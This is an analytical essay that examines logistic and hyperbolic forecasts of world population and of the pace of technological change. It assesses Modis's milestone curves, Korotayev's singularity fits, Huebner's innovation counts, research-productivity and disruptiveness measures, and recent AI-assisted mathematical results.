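The relative growth rate of the population peaked in 1962–63, but the number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990. In 1963, growth of 2.2% on 3.2 billion people added about 70 million a year, while around 1990, growth of 1.75% on 5.3 billion added about 93 million. The yearly increase has since fallen back to about 70 million, although the population is now two and a half times as large as in 1963.

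Confusing the two dates can make the estimated ceiling far too low. On a logistic curve, the peak around 1990 implies a ceiling of about 10.6 billion, twice the population at the time. Using the 1963 peak by mistake would give 6.4 billion, which the world's population passed in the early 2000s.

A damped hyperbola allows for the earlier acceleration but does not solve the problem. On this curve, the first date implies a ceiling of 6.4 billion, twice the population at the time, and the second implies 8.0 billion, one and a half times the population at the time. The estimates disagree, and the population has already passed both. Population growth has slowed more gradually than this curve allows.

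### Current forecasts

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) fits a logistic curve to world population since 1950. The curve gives 9.0 billion people in 2040, close to the 9.17 billion that Modis quotes from the US Census Bureau. Its yearly increase is largest in 1997, several years after the actual peak. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) repeats the fit, connects it with a bell-shaped curve of societal complexity, and describes the population as approaching stabilisation by 2040.

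The fitted curve does not support that description. About 5.9 billion people were alive in 1997, so a plain logistic with its midpoint in that year has a ceiling of twice that, or nearly 12 billion. If the curve passes through 9.0 billion in 2040, the population is still growing by about 58 million a year.

The United Nations (2024) projects births and deaths instead of fitting one curve to the total. It expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, reports that the UN projection passes 10 billion in 2061. Modis's logistic, extended with a ceiling of 11.8 billion, passes that level in about the same year. The two forecasts diverge only later, and by 2100 the logistic is at about 11.1 billion and still rising.

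Bradshaw and colleagues get a similar ceiling by a more direct method. Since 1962 the relative growth rate has fallen in nearly a straight line as the population has grown, as it would in a logistic. Extending the line to zero growth gives a ceiling of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people. They expect the population to reach that ceiling between 2067 and 2076, but a logistic with their constants would be at only about 10.6 billion in 2070 and would approach its ceiling long afterwards. They also acknowledge that any change in the line could alter their estimate of the ceiling.

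A much lower forecast came in August 2026, when the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norick projected that world population would peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that world fertility is already at or below about 2.2 and may have fallen below replacement level in 2026. In their data, fertility is still declining in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. The UN has also lowered its projection for 2100, which in 2024 was 700 million below its figure from a decade earlier.

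Modis's forecast for 2040 may well prove accurate, but that would be little evidence for any particular ceiling, because the population could be close to 9 billion that year and still peak at 9.0 billion, 10.3 billion or nearly 12 billion. Those who expected population growth to slow were right, and it began slowing decades before the hyperbola's 2026 singularity, but their ceilings have been much less reliable. Pearl's were too low, and the new logistic ceilings may be too high because a logistic curve levels off and never falls. If fertility stays below replacement level, the population will shrink, as Japan's already has.

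## Modis's milestones and the claim that change has peaked

There is no equivalent of a census for how fast the world as a whole is changing, so Modis uses the time between major turning points in history, which he calls milestones. In 2002 he concluded from their spacing that the pace of change had peaked in about 1990, and he has defended versions of that conclusion ever since. But in his latest list, from 2026, the most recent gap between milestones is the shortest, so his data do not yet show a slowdown.

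### From thirteen lists to 27 numbers

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, began with 20 milestones that he and colleagues had chosen in a brainstorming session. A logistic curve fitted the milestones, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. He then gathered thirteen lists containing 302 dates. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and one that the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer made for him. He compiled the thirteenth list himself.

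Modis sorted the 302 dates into time intervals that grow longer towards the past, choosing their widths so that each contained one cluster of dates. He used the peaks of the clusters as 28 "canonical" milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis assumed that a milestone matters more if it makes the world more complex, and also if the world then stays as it is for longer:

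Importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

He then treated all the milestones as equally important. If I is their common importance, the formula becomes

complexity added = I / gap

where the gap is the number of years until the next milestone. Modern physics, the car and the aeroplane form one milestone, dated 1900. The next, dated 1950, combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. The first therefore added I/50, and the second, followed by the Internet 45 years later, added I/45. The 28th milestone had no successor yet, which left 27 values. Nothing in the procedure measures complexity separately from the dates.

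Modis plotted the 27 values against the milestones' numbers, from 1 to 27, because on a calendar axis the curve would look flat for billions of years and then almost vertical. If the accumulated complexity follows a logistic in the milestone number x, the amount added at each milestone follows a bell-shaped curve:

complexity added = kL / [(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(k(x − x₀)))]

Here k and L play the same roles as in an ordinary logistic, and x₀ is the midpoint, measured in milestones instead of years.

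### Two curves that both fit

Modis fitted this bell and an exponential to the same 27 values. He compared them using χ² (chi-squared), the sum of the squared distances between curve and data, with each distance measured in units of the data point's error bar. An adequate fit has a χ² close to its degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants. The exponential had a χ² of 28.3 on 25 degrees of freedom, and the logistic had 20.2 on 24. If the exponential were correct, chance would produce a χ² at least that high about 30% of the time. For the logistic the figure is about 70%, so the test rejects neither curve.

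The logistic fits better, lowering χ² by 8.1 with one more constant. That would be strong evidence in its favour if the error bars were reliable. But Modis took them from the spread of dates within each cluster, and some clusters, including those of the last 100 years, had only one entry. He gave these the average error, a choice he called arbitrary. He also warned that χ² does not account for some sources of error, including the assumption of equal importance.

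The two curves differ mainly at the last of the 27 values. The fitted exponential implies a gap of 29 years after 1950 and the fitted logistic implies 42, compared with 45 in the data. Modis himself supplied the dates at both ends of that gap. He wrote that only Sagan's list, among the other twelve, dealt with the twentieth century, and that its calendar format was too coarse to separate recent events.

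A different choice of events could have reversed the result. The exponential puts the milestones after 1950 at about 1979 and 1992. If the list had included the personal computer as a turning point of the late 1970s, both it and the Internet would have fallen close to those dates.

The curves give very different forecasts for the next milestones. The table lists the gap before each new milestone from the 2002 paper, and the dates that *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) gives for the same forecasts.

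| Milestone | Logistic: years since the previous one | Logistic: date | Exponential: years since the previous one | Exponential: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2033 | 13.4 | 2009 |
| 30 | 45 | 2078 | 6.3 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2146 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | 2270 | 1.4 | 2020 |
| 33 | 245 | 2515 | 0.7 | 2021 |

The 2002 paper put milestone 29 at around 2038 because Modis added the 38-year gap between milestones to 2000, the year he was treating as the present. The gap should start at the previous milestone, in 1995, which gives 2033. Both papers use the same 38-year gap, and only its starting point changed.

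On the exponential, each gap is shorter than the previous one by a factor of 2.13. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time:

13.4 + 6.3 + 3.0 + 1.4 + … = 13.4 / (1 − 1/2.13) ≈ 25 years

Infinitely many milestones would therefore have arrived by about 2020 counting from 1995, or by about 2025 counting from 2000. Modis pointed out that, on this curve, people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place".

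Modis took this absurdity as a further argument for the logistic. It does show that the gaps could not keep shrinking by the same factor for much longer. But they could have shrunk more slowly, or settled at a constant length, without any peak in 1990.

### AI as a milestone

Modis (2020), in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, noted that the first three dates predicted by the exponential had passed without a milestone. By 2022 he counted five missed dates. He suggested that the next milestone predicted by the logistic, due in 2033, might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

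In his 2025 paper, Modis decided that the milestone had already arrived with AI, which he dated to 2023, 28 years after the Internet. The logistic had forecast 38 years, too long by a factor of 1.4, and the exponential 13 years, too short by a factor of 2.1. The logistic was closer, which is a success for the 2002 forecast, but this is only one interval, and Modis chose its endpoint himself.

The date is debatable because Modis dates each milestone to when society begins to feel its effects strongly. His new milestone also includes big data and social media, which were in wide use well before 2023. If he had counted social media separately and dated it to about 2008, it would have matched the exponential's first forecast.

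The 2025 paper covers only human history, starting with the domestication of fire. Modis reused Sagan's and Boyer's lists and one he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, after editing them, and a few suggestions from four scientists. The resulting 128 events formed 14 clusters. He fitted the bell-shaped curve to all the events and then separately to the 56 "major" ones, those mentioned at least twice. The midpoint was milestone 13.75 in the first fit and 13.71 in the second.

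Modis's 2026 paper uses the second fit. The table compares that fit's curve with the gaps between the latest milestones in the paper's list. The last column uses the best-fitting constant rate of shrinkage, a factor of 2.3 per milestone, from a straight line through the logarithms of all 13 gaps in the list.

| From | To | Actual gap | Modis's curve | Constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution, 1800 | Modern physics, 1903 | 103 years | 149 | 154 |
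| Modern physics, 1903 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor, 1949 | 46 years | 74 | 67 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor, 1949 | Internet, 1995 | 46 years | 42 | 29 |
| Internet, 1995 | AI, 2023 | 28 years | 29 | 13 |
| AI, 2023 | Next milestone | – | 27 | 5 |
| Next milestone | The one after | – | 35 | 2 |

The last two gaps are longer than they would be if the gaps shrank by a constant factor, so the acceleration may have weakened, which gives Modis some support. However, gaps throughout the list scatter widely around this constant-factor trend. The last gap is 2.2 times as long as the trend implies, and the 4,620-year gap between agriculture and writing is shorter than the trend implies by almost the same factor.

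Weaker acceleration also does not mean decline. The last four gaps between milestones were 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they were still arriving faster at the end of the record. Even on Modis's curve, the present gap would be slightly shorter than the previous one. The first clearly longer gap would run from about 2050 to 2085.

Evidence of a slowdown could come a little earlier, in 2051, if no new milestone has arrived by then and the present gap has passed 28 years. Another milestone in the 2030s would be evidence against the curve, because it would come far earlier than the curve predicts. But people would have to agree that the event was as important as the Internet or the industrial revolution.

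### A peak that moves with the data

The estimated peak has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. The 2002 estimate put it at milestone 27.89, just before the Internet at number 28. The Internet is number 13 in the newer list, so the old peak corresponds to 12.89. Adding AI as number 14 moved the peak by 0.82 of a milestone, to 13.71. This shifted its date from about 1990 to about 2015.

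Modis found a peak in a similar position when he fitted his curve to the 13 critical transitions in Richard Coren's book *The Evolutionary Trajectory*, which a referee of his first paper had told him about. The midpoint fell at number 12.83, or about 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given Coren's coarser list, but said it must be partly luck. In each of these fits, the peak lies less than a third of a milestone before the end of the list. Sandberg and colleagues found the same drift when they fitted logistics to a simulated epidemic that was still accelerating.

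Modis's account of the past also gives reason to doubt that a levelling-off is final. In the 2002 data, he saw seven smaller S-shaped steps in the rate of change, which he labelled cosmic, geological, hominization, *Homo sapiens*, modern human, civilization and scientific. He drew these curves only to guide the eye, because each step had too few points for a proper fit. Between steps, milestones came at a fairly steady rate, in one case for almost 800 million years, from the end of the geological step to the beginning of hominization.

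Modis placed the twentieth century in another steady period and expected the next step to bring slower change, although each of the six earlier steps had led to a faster period. His later dates show the gap between milestones then falling from 46 years to 28, so that period also ended in faster change.

### Choosing and weighing the milestones

The result depends mostly on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. In the 2026 list, the Internet's 28-year gap gives it a complexity of 0.036, with importance (I) set to 1, compared with 0.022 for the milestone before it. If the Internet was only half as important as that milestone, its complexity falls to 0.018, which would mean the peak had already passed. If it was twice as important, its complexity rises to 0.071, close to what a constant rate of acceleration would give.

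Modis replies that the most important milestones must be of comparable importance, because their importance is high on average and varies relatively little. He supports his focus on them with Pareto's rule that 20% of the milestones account for 80% of the complexity. But that rule describes a very unequal distribution. If it also applies within the top 20%, a fifth of those milestones would account for 80% of that group's contribution. His milestones also differ in kind. One is the earliest burial of the dead, while another combines nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor, a world war and the beginning of space flight.

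Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. Most of the other lists were chronologies of a narrower subject, such as fossils or human evolution. The lists were also not fully independent, because Modis assigned Boyer's dates and acknowledged that the twelve other lists had influenced his own.

Sorting events into clusters also affects the curve. If an analyst spaces 28 dates by a constant ratio, from 15.5 billion years to 5 years before 2000, each is about 2.25 times as old as the next, which is close to the factor of 2.13 from Modis's exponential fit. That factor therefore depends heavily on how many milestones the analyst identifies, and Modis's intervals, which widen towards the past, favour a roughly constant ratio between dates.

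The long record helps establish that change has accelerated but contributes little to the estimate of when it peaked. Modis found that dropping all the milestones before humans would hardly change the fit, because the curve is almost purely exponential until recent centuries. He used this finding to answer critics who objected to listing the Big Bang alongside the Internet. In his 2025 paper, he identifies the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, as the effective evidence for the peak.

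Recent events may also seem more important because they are recent. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber observed that the gaps between notable events over 40,000 years appear to shrink towards zero within the next few decades, but asked whether this could be a product of how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he suggested that people and history books may give the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past.

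Suppose, for example, that people always remember one great event from 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40, one from 80 and so on. The gaps in their lists will halve towards the present, whether they write in 1500 or in 2026. Every generation would see history converging on its own time, even if the real rate of change never varied.

Modis raised the same possibility in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook was just as important as the Internet, and he asked whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. In 2025 he answered his own objection, arguing that a handful of supremely important milestones should survive in memory for 700,000 years and that few milestones since the Renaissance could have been forgotten. He added that people had immediately recognised most great milestones, including the Internet and AI.

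This addresses the concern that old milestones are missing, but leaves open whether recent ones are overrated. Modis added AI to the list within two years of the date he assigned to it. Nobody can yet compare AI's long-term importance with that of printing, and without AI on the list, the gap since the previous milestone would still be growing.

### Complexity as the derivative of entropy

In his 2022 paper, Modis gave the bell-shaped curve a theoretical basis in entropy, which he defined as a system's information content. He defined complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time. Entropy is then the accumulation of complexity, or

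C = dS/dt

where C is complexity and S is entropy. In a closed system entropy rises towards a maximum. If it does so along an S-curve, its rate of increase, C, first rises and then falls.

His main illustration comes from the physicist Sean Carroll. Coffee with cream lying on top is easy to describe, and so is coffee with the cream completely mixed in, but the state in between, when swirls of cream run through the coffee, is complicated. Scott Aaronson, Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated a simplified version in 2014 and found that its complexity rose and then fell while its entropy kept increasing.

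The new interpretation changed Modis's claim. In 2002 each of the 27 values was an *increase* in complexity, so a falling curve meant that complexity would grow more slowly. From 2022 the values represent complexity itself and their sum represents entropy, so the same falling curve means that the world will become less complex. His formula does not support this stronger claim. Both papers calculate the change at a milestone as I divided by the gap. The result is always positive, so each milestone adds complexity however far apart the milestones are.

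Modis acknowledges limits to the analogy. He says the relation between complexity and entropy depends on his definitions and cannot be generalised rigorously. He also accepts that the milestones occur in an open system, which exchanges energy with its surroundings, whereas the theory describes closed systems. Complicated structures can keep forming on Earth as long as sunlight supplies the energy, and the Sun has fuel for about another 5 billion years. The analogy is at most a reason to expect an eventual decline, and the claim that the peak falls in our own time depends entirely on the milestones.

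In 2025 and 2026 Modis added an argument from population. On his curves, world population growth peaks 23 to 25 years before complexity, about the time a newborn needs to become a productive adult. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that population decline implies innovation decline. Modis restates this as a claim that a decline in the *growth rate* of population lowers complexity 25 years later. His version goes well beyond Hanson's, because the number of potential inventors is still rising while growth slows. Modis says that the alignment of the two curves does not prove causation.

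Modis also recommends that society try to flatten the curve by slowing down, so that people can enjoy complexity for longer and accumulate more of it. He bases this on the link between slow growth and high ceilings in his simulations with Debecker, but that link was a product of the fitting.

### Korotayev's hyperbola and Panov's list

The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev returned Modis's milestones to the calendar in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He took one divided by each gap as the rate of change and fitted

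rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. The formula reproduces the rates almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is an exact match. It is close to Modis's exponential in another form. If every gap is 2.13 times shorter than the previous one, the time left until they all converge is always 1.9 times the present gap, so the rate is 1.9 divided by the time left.

A second list gave nearly the same result. The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled 20 turning points without knowing of Modis's work. His list begins with the origin of life, and its later entries include the Neolithic revolution, the rise of empires, and the information revolution of about 1950. He and Modis used no source in common, and their lists differ greatly for most of the time before modern humans. Korotayev fitted the same kind of hyperbola to Panov's list and obtained a singularity in 2027. He writes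 that he had many complaints about the choice and dating of events in both lists, and took the lists seriously only after seeing how closely the formulas agreed.

The agreement makes it less likely that Modis's personal preferences produced the general pattern of acceleration. But the almost perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, for a reason Korotayev himself later explained. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), he applied the method to the early universe, where change slowed after the Big Bang, and got an R² of 0.999996, which he concluded was "too good". When each event comes much later than the one before, the gap between them almost equals the time from the Big Bang to the later event. One divided by the gap must then be close to one divided by that time, whatever the events are.

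The same problem affects the histories of life and humanity, with the direction of time reversed. For example, seven invented events could be dated 10 billion, 1 billion, 10 million, 1 million, 31,600, 1,000 and 100 years ago. Successive dates differ by irregular factors of between 10 and 100, yet on logarithmic scales a hyperbola with its singularity at the present fits the rates with an R² above 0.999. Real milestones lie closer together, so the effect is less extreme, but a high R² over billions of years still gives little information about the last century.

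Estimates of the singularity date depend on the method and on the latest events. Panov used a different calculation on his own list and got 2004, which is 23 years before Korotayev's date. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 from his own list. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list would put the next milestone about 17 years after 1995, in about 2012 instead of 2023.

Korotayev interprets the singularity, like the one in population growth, as a sign that the old pattern is about to end, not that change will become infinitely fast. He thinks the pace of change in general has already begun to slow, and cites studies of slower scientific, technological and economic growth. He also sees a direct connection between the pace of change and population, which grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between successive turning points in human history. Panov found that the gaps in his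 list shrank by a factor of 2.67.

*How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, a 2011 paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, studies profound social changes on shorter time scales. Modis cites it as support for expecting complexity to decrease at some time in the future, a much weaker claim than that of a peak in 1990 or 2015.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) question whether such fits can reveal a coming slowdown. They fitted both Modis's and Panov's milestones with a model in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Each addition multiplies the number of workable combinations by a constant factor, so new things appear faster as they accumulate, at a rate that follows a hyperbola.

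In Bellina and colleagues' model, the singularity appears only when time is continuous. If time advances in separate steps, growth is still explosive, but the total is finite after every step and the calculation can continue past the supposed singularity. They also reject the idea that milestones and population follow the same law, since the number of people rose along a hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate of new ones did.

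They agree that limited resources could slow growth, but their equations fit the milestones without including such a limit. They therefore consider the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite practically unrelated to any slowdown.

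## Inventions, patents and research output as tests of a peak

If the pace of change has peaked, records that Modis did not compile should show the peak too. Researchers have counted inventions, patents and scientific papers, and economists have measured how much growth research produces. Several of these measures have fallen at some point in the past 150 years. A fall could mean that people make fewer breakthroughs, that each breakthrough costs more, or that breakthroughs have less effect on people's lives. No single measure can test all three.

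| Measure | What it counts | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic innovations | Products and processes that start a new industry | Fewer breakthroughs |
| Notable events per person | Entries in a history of science and technology, divided by world population | Fewer breakthroughs per person |
| Patents per person | Legal claims to inventions, large and small | Inventive activity, and breakthroughs only indirectly |
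| Research productivity | Percentage growth per researcher | Costlier breakthroughs |
| Disruptiveness | Whether later papers stop citing a paper's predecessors | Whether the typical paper breaks with earlier work |
| Long-open problems | Solutions to questions that experts posed years earlier | Fewer breakthroughs, in the fields that have such questions |
| Output per hour | Economic output divided by hours worked | Less effect on life, in economic terms |

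### Marchetti's waves of innovation

Marchetti (1980), in *Society as a Learning System*, applied the logistic to basic innovations listed by the German economist Gerhard Mensch. For each one, Mensch recorded the date of the original invention and the date of the innovation that brought it into industry. The dates fell into three waves. Marchetti fitted one logistic to the inventions in each wave and another to the innovations, then extended the pattern to a fourth wave.

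| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Forecast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of inventions | 1775 | 1833 | 1905 | 1968 |
| Midpoint of innovations | 1828 | 1880 | 1937 | 1992 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of inventions | 120 | 85 | 55 | 38 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of innovations | 47 | 33 | 23 | 16 |

The innovation waves came about 55 years apart, and each was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 1.4. Marchetti expected 80% of the fourth wave's innovations between 1984 and 2000, and guessed that about 100 new industries would begin before the end of the century. He expected the wave to be strongest in about 1990, the date Modis later gave for the peak of change as a whole. Marchetti, though, saw this as one peak in a series and drew two more waves after the fourth.

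Energy prices had jumped near the midpoint of each earlier wave and again around 1980, so he expected the price of oil to fall sharply within a few years. It fell from about $37 a barrel in 1980 to about $14 in 1986. He was also right to expect innovations in information technology and genetic engineering. Hydrogen-fuelled cars and hypersonic aircraft, which he also suggested, did not become significant industries.

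It is hard to say whether 100 new industries appeared, because that depends on what counts as one. Mensch's third wave includes penicillin and the transistor, but also the zipper and the ballpoint pen. The dates are just as debatable. His chronology of the locomotive runs from James Watt's low-pressure steam engine in 1769 to the opening of George Stephenson's Stockton–Darlington railway in 1825, a span as long as the gap between two waves.

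The close fits are weak evidence for the theory. Marchetti plotted the cumulative share of each wave's own innovations, which has to rise from zero to 100%. Any cluster of dates that is densest in the middle produces an S-curve when plotted this way.

The gap after the fourth wave is a better test. On the same pattern, the next innovations would centre on 2047 and hardly begin before the early 2040s, leaving a lull of about four decades. Smartphones and generative AI both became large industries in that period. The smartphone could count as a late product of the fourth wave, but generative AI is much harder to place there.

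### Huebner's peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events per year by world population and found that the rate peaked in the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth.

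He reasoned that if technology has a limit and the population is constant, innovation should follow a bell curve, with its peak halfway to the limit. To allow for a growing population, he made the bell taller and narrower as the population rose. The fitted formula is

r = 15.11 P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²)

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. The curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 and falls to about 5 by 2004. In 2024 it drops below 3, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

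Huebner then multiplied r by the population and summed the result over all time to estimate an "economic limit", the technology that is both physically possible and worth developing. By this calculation, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. If 7,198 events made up 85% of the total, about 1,300 comparable ones remained.

The 1873 peak applies only to r, the rate per person. Multiplying r by the population gives total events per year, which on Huebner's curve rises from about 21 in 1873 to about 41 in 1980 before falling. Dividing by population therefore makes the peak more than a century earlier. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had produced more innovations than the nineteenth.

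He also examined patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, which peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, pointed out that newer data put it at 95%.

The US patent rate later passed the old peak. US residents received about 167,000 patents for inventions in 2019, or roughly 510 per million people, while the decade averages on Huebner's chart never reach 400. A Brookings Institution study, reported by Computerworld, found that US inventiveness was at its highest since the industrial revolution. The patent rate has therefore not followed the bell curve, but the new record does not prove that inventors are making more breakthroughs. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent law changed a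 great deal over the period. From the 1980s, American courts made it easier to patent software and genetically modified organisms.

### Which events, and divided by what?

Critics objected both to the list and to the division by population. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and said it had no basis as a measure of innovation (Adler 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*, *New Scientist*). Huebner had argued that a subjective list is still useful if its compilers apply the same criteria throughout. The Adam Smith Institute reports some support for him from a 2012 analysis by Michael Woodley, which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's rates and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, an independent survey of achievement. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, and most of the decline on Huebner's curve comes later.

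Smart accepted that the innovations people notice might be declining, but argued that more and more progress happens "under the hood". A modern car looks much like an old one, but designing and building it takes a vast amount of computing. Huebner replied that an advance that historians of technology miss is probably minor. This rule is reasonable for counting breakthroughs, but it leaves out thousands of small improvements that may together matter more to the driver.

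Huebner thought the list instead overcounted recent innovations. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and removing such repeats would make the decline steeper. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing rather than using lists. He told Adler that some of these capabilities had grown exponentially but others had not.

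Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected to dividing innovations by world population, arguing that the people who produce innovations make up a shrinking share of it. If 500 million people live in countries that produce ten important inventions a year, and another billion live in countries that produce none, the world rate is 6.7 per billion people. If the second group grows to 5.5 billion, the rate falls to 1.7, although nobody has become less inventive.

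Recent data support this objection. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify 54,079 innovations dating up to 1999 in English Wikipedia. At any time in the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than 10% of the world's population produced half of all innovations. Population growth in other countries therefore lowers Huebner's rate without revealing much about the leading countries.

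The new data also contradict the decline he found in the United States. Buera and colleagues report that American innovations per person rose steadily over the last century, while Britain and Germany stagnated. Like Modis's milestones, the new data may give too much weight to recent events. Buera and colleagues compared countries with one another to check for a bias towards English-speaking ones, but this comparison cannot reveal a bias towards recent decades.

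Modis accepted that innovation would slow. He told Adler that the world was "presently at the peak of its rate of change", with as much change ahead as behind, whereas Huebner's curve had only 15% remaining. Both men used a bell-shaped curve, but their peaks were more than a century apart.

Huebner's data are consistent with explanations other than a technological limit. In a review quoted in MetaFilter's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Smart suggested that people lose interest in developing technology once it meets their needs. Huebner thought the limit might lie in the human brain, and named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again.

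### The rising cost of ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving. They started from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the end of the paper's data each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

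"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that, across the US economy as a whole, research effort had grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The economy's productivity growth rate is the product of the two, so it fell by a factor of only about 1.8. By the paper's estimate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

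Wladawsky-Berger (2018) connects the result with the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that the United States has used up most of its "low-hanging fruit", such as abundant land and the main inventions of the industrial revolution. Falling research productivity fits that argument, but it does not imply a ceiling. Bloom and his colleagues describe the level of technology, A, with an equation of the form

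A'/A = cSA^(−β)

where S is research effort, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If S stops growing, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β) in the long run. With β at about 3, their estimate for the whole economy, technology doubles each time the research period becomes eight times as long. Growth slows drastically but never stops.

The apparent steepness of the decline depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose a research team of fixed size raises a crop's yield by 2 bushels an acre every year. That is 2.9% growth when the yield is 70 bushels an acre, but 1.4% when it is 140. The team's measured productivity has halved, although the team adds as much grain as before. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement about the data and stresses that the result holds when researchers measure progress "in a particular way".

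In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) raise a different objection. They doubt that less productive researchers explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Agricultural research can take decades to affect harvests, so comparing this year's spending with this year's growth can pair research with results it didn't produce. It is hard to dispute that each advance in chips has become more expensive, but less certain that the same is true across the whole economy.

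### Less disruptive papers and patents

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) used citations to measure whether research breaks with earlier work. Their article in *Nature*, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, compares three groups of later papers:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that adds to them scores closer to −1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

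Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* presented this as a claim that innovation had dropped by at least 90%. But the figure is a fall in an average, and the number of papers published each year grew enormously. Park and his colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. If the index is right, science was producing about as many breakthroughs as before, along with far more routine work. That is closer to Bloom's finding that each advance takes more research effort than to Huebner's decline.

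Changes in how people cite can also lower the index. Suppose 6 later papers cite only the paper itself, 2 cite both it and its references, and 12 cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. If longer reference lists raise the number citing only the references from 12 to 72, the index falls to 4/80, or 0.05, although the response to the paper itself is unchanged. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised this objection and call the effect citation inflation.

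Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) found that much of the decline in measured disruptiveness came from papers whose references are missing from the database. With no references recorded, later papers can't be counted as citing them, so such a paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Missing references are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive. Park's team replied that the decline persists after they adjust for these records. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, and the data end before the recent advances in AI.

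### Solved problems and output per hour in 2026

Mathematics offers a test that depends less on hindsight, because mathematicians publish lists of important problems before anyone solves them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit.

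Theoretical computer science changed just as quickly. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was a standard assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a question that had been open for decades. They credited AI with the main ideas, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

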